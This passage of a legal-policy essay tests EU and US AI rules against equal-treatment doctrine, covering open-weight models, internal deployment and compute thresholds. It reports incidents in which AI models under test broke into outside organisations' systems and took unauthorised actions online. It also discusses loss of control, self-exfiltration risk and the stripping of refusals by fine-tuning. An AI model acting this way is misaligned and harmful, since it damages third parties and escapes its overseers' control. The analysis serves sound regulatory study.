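"Open-weight" and "open-source" are therefore different categories. A company that lets everybody download its model but bans commercial use has an open-weight model and does not qualify for the lighter duties. The Act requires only the public summary of training data, which is less than many open-source campaigners want. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

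The Commission allows some safety measures. A developer may verify users before they download a model, as long as the checks do not discriminate, for example by nationality. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety. Neither measure is likely to stop a determined attacker. A verified user can pass the model on, because the licence must allow redistribution, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by licence terms.

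### How far behind are open models?

A court comparing open and closed models would first ask whether they can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes to track progress over time. The best closed model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

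Other measurements mostly give longer lags than Kimi's. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months. In October, Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the strongest open model, GLM-5.3, level on cyber tasks with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

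An open model can still be a fair comparator despite a lag of this length, because the court would compare it with all the closed models that a rule covers, including those that are no longer the best. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the model matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. If a closed model was dangerous enough to regulate in September, an equally capable open model probably still was in November.

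Under the AI Act, providers of equally capable models should in principle have the same duties, because open models lose the lighter duties once they pose a systemic risk. In practice, much depends on the Act's presumption that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took only 5.8 × 10^24, but it scores 148 on Epoch's capabilities index. The original GPT-4 scores 126 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Unless the Commission designates a model like Kimi K2.5 as posing a systemic risk, its provider can keep the lighter duties. This is a weakness of the threshold rather than special treatment for open models, since a closed model trained with as little computing power would also avoid the systemic-risk duties.

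### Safeguards after a download

Two models with the same score can carry different risks. The provider of a closed model can filter requests and answers on its own servers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and find and close suspicious accounts. If someone gets around these safeguards, the provider can often fix them for all users at once.

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the behavior the developer trained into it, but not the developer's filters or account checks. The trained refusals may not last either, because anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. Semafor describes the removal of guardrails as the main drawback of open-weight models, particularly for their cyber and biological capabilities.

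A developer can aim for a more durable safeguard by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user has to supply the missing knowledge. This seems more promising for methods of making a pathogen, for example, than for hacking. Defenders and attackers both use a model's ability to find flaws in software, and a developer can't easily remove one use without the other.

Unlike the legal distinction in *Hartlauer*, the difference in safeguards between open and closed models has a real effect, but it makes open models harder to control. It therefore does little to help a government that wants to exempt them.

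### Where do refused users go?

If a regulated closed model refuses a request, the user can try an open one. There appears to be no published study of how many refused users do this, and such a study would be hard to carry out. The closed model's provider sees the refusal but not what the user does next, and a person who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no record with anyone.

Figures are available for general use, but that is a different question. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's interface for developers had handled at the end of March. They consider open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding work behind Anthropic's commercial success.

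So open models are realistic substitutes for many customers, who could save money by switching. Mozilla found that the best open model cost about 60% as much as the leading closed one. We can infer little about would-be attackers from these customers, because attackers may care more about avoiding refusals than about price. Switching also doesn't always remove every safeguard, since a company that hosts open models, such as Fireworks, could screen requests itself. The largest models also need expensive servers, which should deter some amateurs but probably not a well-funded criminal group.

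People who do switch may also do more harm with an open-weight model that never refuses, so fewer of them would be enough to cancel the benefit of regulating closed models.

The AI Act's exemption probably causes little of this movement. It spares open-source providers some documentation, and attackers do not choose a model based on whether its developer has filed that documentation. If users move, the main causes are probably the nature of open weights and the computing threshold. Developers also gain little by publishing a model just to qualify for the exemption, because they would save some administrative work but lose the right to charge for access.

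### Is openness a reason for leniency?

The main safety argument for lighter duties is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can test a model without the developer's permission, look at its internal workings and check the developer's claims. Because this argument relates directly to the aim of safety, it is more useful in court than a general appeal to innovation.

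Outside scrutiny supports only some of the possible exemptions, though. It can replace part of the paperwork, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release, because outsiders usually begin their tests afterward. If they discover that the model helps people build a weapon, the developer can publish a corrected version, but those who want the weapon will keep the old one.

Openness also helps research and competition. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers use another model to diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. Krikorian argues that neither group could have rented what it needed from a large AI company. Such benefits fit the AI Act's aim of supporting innovation, although neither example involves a model near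 the frontier.

Duties are also difficult to enforce after release. In recital 112 of the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers noted that compliance measures may be harder to implement once an open-source model is out. They concluded that early notification is especially important for such models, but not that the duties should be lighter.

The difficulty of enforcing rules on open-weight models better justifies lighter duties after publication than an exemption from testing before it. Before publication, one company holds the weights, and a regulator can treat it much as it would a closed developer. Enforcement becomes impractical only once the weights are public. In *Stoß*, the Court was lenient about foreign betting websites that Germany could not easily block, but a legislature that exempts open models from tests before release would be creating the gap itself.

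People who worry that release is irreversible go further and want stricter rules for open models. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but with open weights it would have to track down copies on computers all over the world. The Commission also regards a serious breach in which someone steals a systemic-risk model's weights as an incident that the provider must report under the Act, yet the provider may publish those same weights if it has properly assessed and reduced the risks.

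Guarding against the theft of model weights while allowing developers to publish them is less contradictory than it sounds, because a developer can test whether a model is suitable for release before publishing it, while theft can happen before any such testing. But the developer's assessment has to be right the first time, whereas a closed provider can notice a mistake within a week and correct it.

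The time lag is the best argument against stricter rules. If open models reach a given level of cyber capability four to seven months after closed ones, software companies have that long to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Some of the danger may have passed by the time everyone can download a model with that capability. How much will vary, since a web browser may update itself overnight, while a hospital may run the same old machines for ten years. The lag is also only an average, so a law could not assume that the next open model will take as long to catch up.

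Another objection to stricter rules is that the strongest open models come from China, so a European ban on publishing weights might bind mainly European developers while those models stayed available elsewhere. The Act applies to foreign providers that place their models on the EU market, but a European attacker could still get a copy. This weakens the case for a strict European rule, though the rule could still prevent new releases by companies that obey it.

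A closed developer could use EU equal treatment law to argue for stricter rules on open-weight models, since that law also forbids treating different situations alike without good reason. The developer could say that a release nobody can undo calls for more tests than one the provider can withdraw. But it would gain little by winning, since the remedy would be more duties for its rivals. A court reviewing an EU law would also probably leave such a contested choice to the legislature.

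### A national licence that exempts open weights

Suppose a Member State wants to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks. It requires a licence for any model that scores above 320 on the index that Raschka used. To get one, a provider must test the model for dangerous capabilities, check its customers' identities and block harmful requests. Models that anyone can download are exempt. A company from another Member State, whose closed model scores 337, challenges the law. (Whether the AI Act leaves room for such a law is even more doubtful than for a ban on training, because the Act already regulates which models may come onto the market.)

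The company could point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same score and needs no licence. The case closely resembles *Hartlauer*. The exempt product can do much the same work at the same scale, and a customer using it through an ordinary chat window might not notice the difference. The exemption is permanent and any developer can use it. It also depends on how the developer distributes the model, a matter of legal and commercial form that does not make a cyberattack any less harmful.

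The exemption might even encourage the riskier kind of release, in which developers give up control of their models. A developer that did not want to apply for a licence could publish its weights and earn money from optional support and premium features. The relief in the AI Act spares developers some documentation, whereas this exemption would spare them the tests, the identity checks and perhaps the refusal of a licence.

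The government could reply that a developer can't check the identity of people who download a model from somebody else. That is true, and it would justify exempting the developer from identity checks, but not from testing the model before publication. If the government relied on scrutiny by researchers, it would have to show why their tests after release are as good as the tests it requires of closed providers before release. Under *Hartlauer*, any remaining doubt would count against the government.

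Setting the licensing threshold higher might not save the law. No open-weight model has reached a score of 350, so at that threshold the exemption would not yet cover any model. But hardly any dentists were using the Austrian exemption either, and the Court still objected to what group practices could do. Judging by recent progress, an open-weight model would probably pass 350 within months.

The AI Act differs from this licence in what it exempts. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce that risk whether the models are open or closed, so the exemption ends where the danger is meant to become serious. Below that point, openness substitutes for some of the documents that the Act no longer requires, and the Act's support for innovation helps explain the rest of the exemption. Because the Act is EU legislation, the EU courts would also apply the lighter review under which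 they upheld the emissions scheme and the snus ban. A closed developer could argue that the threshold for systemic risk is in the wrong place, but that complaint has little to do with open source.

The Member State could make its licence requirement consistent by requiring the same tests before any model above the threshold becomes available in any form. The developer of an open model would have to show that it was safe enough without identity checks or filters, which might be impossible for the strongest models. The state could still exempt models already published when the law took effect, because it cannot recall those copies. Tolerating them while preventing new ones would follow the same logic as the EU's policy on cigarettes and snus.

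## Models used only inside the company that built them

A developer can keep a model for use only inside the company instead of publishing its weights. Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary on whether the Act covers such use, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

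Researchers worry most about companies using an internal model to design and train the next one, because capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them.

No article of the AI Act explicitly addresses internal deployment. Whether the Act applies to it depends on phrases from EU product law, which mostly covers goods that companies sell.

### Can a company place a model on the market by using it itself?

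Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article refers only to placing them on the market. This difference matters because the Act's main duties for frontier AI apply to models.

It is easier to show that the Act covers internal use of AI systems than of models. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and a developer that gives a coding assistant to its engineers in Paris appears to do that. Pistillo finds further support in Article 2(1)(b), which covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and in Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. A Californian company might therefore come under the Act if it sends its Paris staff research that an internal system produced in San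 Francisco.

But covering the system achieves little by itself, because a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system. The company could meet every duty for the assistant without testing the model inside it.

For models, one solution is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition includes supplying a model free of charge for use in a commercial activity, which a company arguably does when it uses its own model at work. Pistillo points out that the Commission's guidelines list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. But it is odd to say that a company has put a model on the market when nobody outside the company can get it. Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

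He prefers an argument based on recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs an interface, tools and access to computers before it can do much research, and these make it part of a system. On this view, the duties for models begin when the developer sets the model up for its staff.

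Opponents can answer that a recital may help judges interpret an article but cannot override it. They can also cite another sentence of recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. That sentence exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that writes training code for the company's next commercial model would qualify, because that work may be essential to a product that doesn't exist yet.

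Lawmakers added in the same recital that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This suggests that they did not want the exemption for internal processes to cover the most capable models. One could still argue that no obligation is relevant until the model is on the market.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model creates another difficulty because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This exception is narrow if it covers only prototypes that engineers are still working on, but if it also covers finished models that carry out research, it exempts the internal use that causes most concern.

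Pistillo argues that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would have a strange result. The Act could cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful model. This is close to a consistency argument and gives judges a reason to prefer the broader reading. But he acknowledges that the result might fit the lighter regime lawmakers chose for general-purpose models, and he regards the question as open.

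### Research with a model and research on a model

Even if the Act covers internal deployment in principle, Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service specifically for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A broad reading of this exclusion could exempt much of what an AI laboratory does. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because a general-purpose model that also answers customers' emails has more than one purpose, and because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service.

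To separate the two kinds of research, he borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of the substance a year, while scaling up a production process is product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault is scientific research, and a company's use of a model to make its training runs more efficient is product-oriented.

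The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery about how models learn may also end up in a commercial model, whatever the researchers intended. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the blurred line between exempt research and regulated deployment could let companies keep systems in everyday use entirely outside the rules.

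Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development *on* a system or model before the provider markets it or puts it into service. Pistillo takes this to cover the work before deployment, such as choosing an architecture and training the model. On that reading, the exclusion would no longer apply once staff started using the model for their work.

In practice, testing and use overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of deploying several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. An engineer who writes code with such a version also learns what is wrong with it. A company could therefore describe months of ordinary work as testing, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

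### The Code of Practice and California's law

Providers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show how they meet their duties. The Code cannot extend the Act, but it was clearly written with internal use in mind. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable.

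They must also report how they have used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. And they must outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

These commitments narrow the gap left by the phrase "placing on the market." A company that plans to sell a model in the EU has to consider the model's risks while still training it and using it internally. But if a company never intends to release the model, or will sell it only outside the EU, the commitments may not apply.

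California's SB 53 is clearer. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large frontier developers, defined by computing power and revenue, to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers still judge their own risks, but the duty applies even when a model has no customers.

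California's SB 53 already contains a workable duty on internal use. The law does not bind an EU court, but it would weaken a government's argument that it left a gap because nobody can write such a duty.

### The same model before and after release

Suppose a law required developers to test a model and obtain approval before offering it to anyone outside the company, but let them use it internally until then. The exempt businesses in *Hartlauer* only resembled the regulated ones, whereas under this law the exempt model and the regulated one can be the same file, with the same capabilities before and after release. The exemption is also open to every developer.

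Identical models are not equally dangerous in every setting, however, so the comparison depends on which risk the law is meant to reduce.

| Risk | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | None, though employees could misuse the model | Present, and greater with more users |
| Theft of the weights | Present once there is a model worth stealing | Still present, unless the weights are public |
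| Loss of control | Present, perhaps with wide access to the company's own computers | Present, with more copies in more places |
| AI speeding up its own development | Present from the first internal use | Still present, and shared if customers also develop AI |

If the law is only about misuse by customers, it makes sense to apply it when a model is released. A model that outsiders can't reach is then not a relevant comparator, just as the German hospital pharmacies were not, because they did not sell to the public. But if the law is meant to prevent loss of control, distinguishing between released and internal models looks arbitrary. A model that can copy itself out of a data centre could do so from the developer's own servers, where it may have access to training code that customers would not see.

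For AI that speeds up its own development, the period before release may matter more than the period after. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal use as "upstream" of release because it influences which models a company releases later and how soon. A test at release might show that a new model is safe to sell, but it would come too late to affect how the company had used that model to build its successor.

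### How much research do AI agents do?

The size of this risk depends partly on how much research AI can already do. OpenAI published measurements from its own staff and agents in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finished tasks without human help:

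| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considered humans central to AI development.

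These figures show that internal use already contributes to AI research, and that the agents' success rate on longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. They do not show that AI can run a laboratory by itself, and they group all of OpenAI's agents together, so the share of the work done by unreleased models is unclear. If engineers could have done the same research with a model already on sale, a rule that applied on release would have covered that model.

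### When test models reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that bear more directly on harm to outsiders. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into three organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September.

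In its later assessment, Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on released models.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that, in a separate incident during its testing, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. This was not strictly internal deployment, because a government body was running the tests.

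These facts don't establish whether each model was already on the market when the incident happened, so they cannot prove that unreleased models are especially dangerous. A developer could fairly object if a regulator used them that way. But they do show that a model can harm outsiders when no customer is using it, and whether the model was also on sale made no difference to an organisation whose systems Claude entered.

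Under a law that applied only on release, the developer might have to report a break-in by a model released in June but not an identical break-in by one due for release in October. The AI Act's exemption for pre-release testing, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A simulation that accidentally reaches real companies doesn't fit well into either the exempt category or the real-world one.

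### A reason to keep models internal

A rule that takes effect when a model is released also gives developers a reason to postpone the release. A company could use its best model to write software or design drugs, then sell those products instead of access to the model. Or it could release a weaker model and keep the stronger one for research.

Suppose a model is useful for 18 months. The developer would normally use it internally for six months, with a 0.4% total risk of losing control of it, and then sell it for a year, with a further 0.6% risk. The monthly risk is slightly higher before release in this example because the model has more access to the company's systems and no outsider has tested it. A new law halves the risk after release but does not change the risk before release.

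| What the developer does | Risk before release | Risk after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, release after 6 months | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Law, release after 6 months | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Law, release after 12 months | 0.8% | 0.15% | 0.95% |
| Law, no release | 1.2% | 0% | 1.2% |

Delaying release by six months removes most of the law's benefit, and never releasing the model creates more risk than there would have been without the law. If the monthly risk were the same before and after release, never releasing the model would cancel the law's benefit but do no additional harm.

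Most developers would probably not postpone a release to avoid legal duties, because they earn money by selling access to their models and a rival may soon have a better one. There appears to be no public evidence that any company has done this. But the incentive to delay will grow as models get better at research, because a company may then gain more from using its best model to build the next one than from selling it for a few extra months.

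As in *Hartlauer*, the Court might not require evidence that anyone was using the exemption. A government could reply that internal use is usually temporary, as it was for GPT-4, and that the Court tends to accept temporary exceptions. But the pharmacist's heirs had a fixed deadline of 12 months, whereas a developer decides when the internal stage ends and may never end it.

### Fewer users, trained staff and free research

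The obvious reason to treat internal use more leniently is that fewer people have access. This lowers the risk of misuse, because a company with 5,000 employees is less likely to include a terrorist than a service with a hundred million users. It matters less for loss of control, because a handful of employees can run thousands of agents at once, and the danger then depends more on what the agents can do and access than on how many people started them.

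Governments could also point out that the staff are experts who know the model's weaknesses and can notice strange behaviour, switch the model off and correct it before the public sees it. But experts can't read everything their agents do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 test transcripts for incidents, and that the search at first missed the fourth break-in. The company then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

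That episode can support either side. The company looked for the incidents, published them and signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week independent investigation. A government could cite this as evidence that developers police themselves. A challenger would reply that the company took these steps after the break-ins and that a less careful company might have done nothing. The argument about expertise would be much stronger if the law exempted only companies that monitored their internal models and let outsiders check the results.

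Freedom of research, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, is a better reason for some exemptions. Scientists could hardly work if they needed approval for every small experiment, and some have to build flawed models to learn how to prevent the flaws. This supports exempting work in controlled conditions, but not a model that thousands of employees use every day to write code, even if the company calls itself a research laboratory.

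A government could also argue that regulators cannot easily see what happens inside a company, and that early disclosure might expose trade secrets. Both problems are real, but regulators already handle confidential information about unreleased medicines, and a duty to assess risks and keep records would reveal less than a duty to publish the results.

A Member State that adopted the release-only law to prevent loss of control would therefore be in much the same position as Austria. It could save the law by imposing basic duties on internal use, or by presenting the law as a protection against misuse, if that was its real aim. An exemption for isolated internal models, with no access to the internet or to training systems, would also be much easier to defend.

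The AI Act would probably fare better, even on a narrow reading. The EU courts review EU laws less strictly, lawmakers considered internal use when they wrote recital 97, and providers of models bound for the EU market must already consider risks before release. A court could also remove much of the inconsistency by adopting Pistillo's interpretation. But that might be unfair to the first company the Commission fined, which could argue that it had no clear warning that the duties applied to a model it had never sold.

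### Anthropic's rules for its own models

Anthropic's decisions of 30 November 2026 are a useful example of separate rules for release, training and internal research, although a private company does not have to satisfy the consistency requirement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

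Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a passage of the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two main reasons for the delay: to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

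Anthropic's rule for internal research is much milder. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance.

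These measures are easier to reconcile if they address different risks. The release pause makes sense as a way to prevent misuse, since Amodei linked it to better misuse filters, which matter less when only employees have access. The delay in pretraining addresses risks that begin with training, such as theft. If all the measures were meant to prevent loss of control, they would look inconsistent, because Anthropic would be withholding a model from customers indefinitely while letting its own researchers use it after two weeks for the work most likely to speed up AI development. A legislature could likewise defend different rules for release and internal use on the grounds that each rule applies at the stage where its risk arises.

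Fourteen days may not be long enough. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Amodei himself proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. A company that waited that long alone might fall behind, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would reduce this problem by making the company's domestic competitors wait too.

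Outsiders also struggle to check voluntary measures. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Amodei's answer to such doubts is to have independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. According to Nolan, he now wants them for internal training runs as well. A duty that began with training would apply even if the company never released the model, so the company could no longer avoid it by postponing release.

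## Computing-power and revenue thresholds

A duty that begins with training would cover every student who trains a model unless the law also set a minimum size. The EU, California and New York all measure size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and New York also consider the developer's revenue.

### Where the laws draw the line

| | AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
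|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| What counts | Work before deployment that improves the model, including the generation of synthetic training data | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The original training run and later training or fine-tuning |
| Revenue | No threshold | Most duties apply only above $500 million a year | Most duties apply only above $500 million a year |
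| In force | August 2025 for new models | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The AI Act's threshold only creates a presumption. A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that any attempt to rebut the presumption must be based on what the model can do.

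The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

SB 53 gives officials no such power. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with less computing power is outside the law however capable it is. DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same threshold. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it and report serious incidents. Only "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish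 a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

According to a summary on JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act of December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Polk describes the new computing threshold as identical to California's, so the rule for distilled models appears to be gone.

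Illinois has a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could override, or pre-empt, these laws, but it appears not to have done so. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026, none of which would pre-empt stronger state laws.

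### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's data on model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. He said these included some models that had advanced the frontier.

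The states' method of counting computing power does not seem to bring these models back into scope. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve problems. It also quotes the company as saying that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

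But the statement says only "most". Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more computing power without contradicting it. He guesses that some versions of the cheaper Opus fall below the threshold. If he is right, SB 53 still covers the models that matter most, and the gap affects the tier just below them.

SB 53's main duties apply model by model, even if Anthropic has trained a model above the threshold and so is a large frontier developer. The company would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, or include it in the assessments of internal use that it sends to the state. If that model caused a serious incident, the law would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. New York's law uses the same definition and will probably exclude the same models.

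The AI Act would cover nearly all of them. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half the American threshold but five times the European one. To avoid the presumption, a developer would have to use no more than 10^25 operations, and Kaplan's statement doesn't show that any frontier Claude model used so little.

The counting rules matter more for models close to a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the American threshold. If the developer later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model, the new version reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model in both states. If the developer instead trains a more efficient model from scratch, the count restarts at zero.

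Suppose a large model uses 3 × 10^25 operations to write training text for a smaller one, which the developer then trains with 8 × 10^25. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, so the EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, and the developer could argue the total is only 8 × 10^25, which is below that law's threshold. A developer could therefore use distillation to give much of a regulated model's ability to one that SB 53 doesn't cover, which is presumably why the first version of New York's law had a separate rule for distillation.

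A model above every threshold may still cause an incident that nobody has to report. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state may well have meant the threshold for harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or falls under another heading, such as a catastrophe with more than 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage.

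### Is computation still an objective criterion?

Under *Arcelor*, the criterion for a first step must be objective and suit the law's aim. Training computation met that condition fairly well in 2024. Developers plan it in advance, so a company can usually tell before training starts whether the duties will apply. More computation had also produced better models for years, and the few models then above 10^25 operations were among the best in the world.

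Computation is as easy to count now as it was then, but it has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year:

| Year | Operations needed for the same capability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
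| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The model is as dangerous in year 3 as in year 0, though the world's defences may have improved. A legislature that considered only the number of computing operations would exempt a nearly perfect comparator.

The EU's threshold may also become too broad as chips get cheaper. More companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and some of them will train models that are nowhere near the frontier. The threshold may then impose duties on a mediocre model while sparing a better one whose developer used computing power more efficiently. Kimi K2.5, a capable open model, already falls below the threshold.

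Under the AI Act, the provider of a mediocre model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate an efficient model below it. This makes the Act much easier to defend than a law with a fixed number. If a provider complained about an equally capable rival below the threshold, the answer would be that the Commission can designate the rival. That answer would be less convincing if the Commission had known about such models for years and never designated one. Judges might then look at what the authorities had tolerated as well as at the text, as in the German gambling cases.

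Even so, the provider would probably lose. The legislature needed a simple rule, and the EU courts would ask only whether its choice was manifestly inappropriate.

A Member State that copied California's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would find it harder to justify. The state could argue that a fixed threshold gives companies certainty, but a presumption with exceptions gives nearly as much. Under *Hartlauer*, a developer just above the threshold could point to a rival just below it whose model has the same capabilities, and the state would have to explain why the difference in computation mattered.

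### What the duty of review demands

*Arcelor* also requires the legislature to review its choice at reasonable intervals. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, but the Commission wrote in its 2024 questions and answers that it "may" update the threshold, for example by changing the number or adding other thresholds.

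The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the Commission has to judge when an update is necessary. But "shall" means that if the Commission concludes the threshold is out of date, it cannot leave it unchanged for convenience.

The procedure is quick by EU standards. Under Article 97, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

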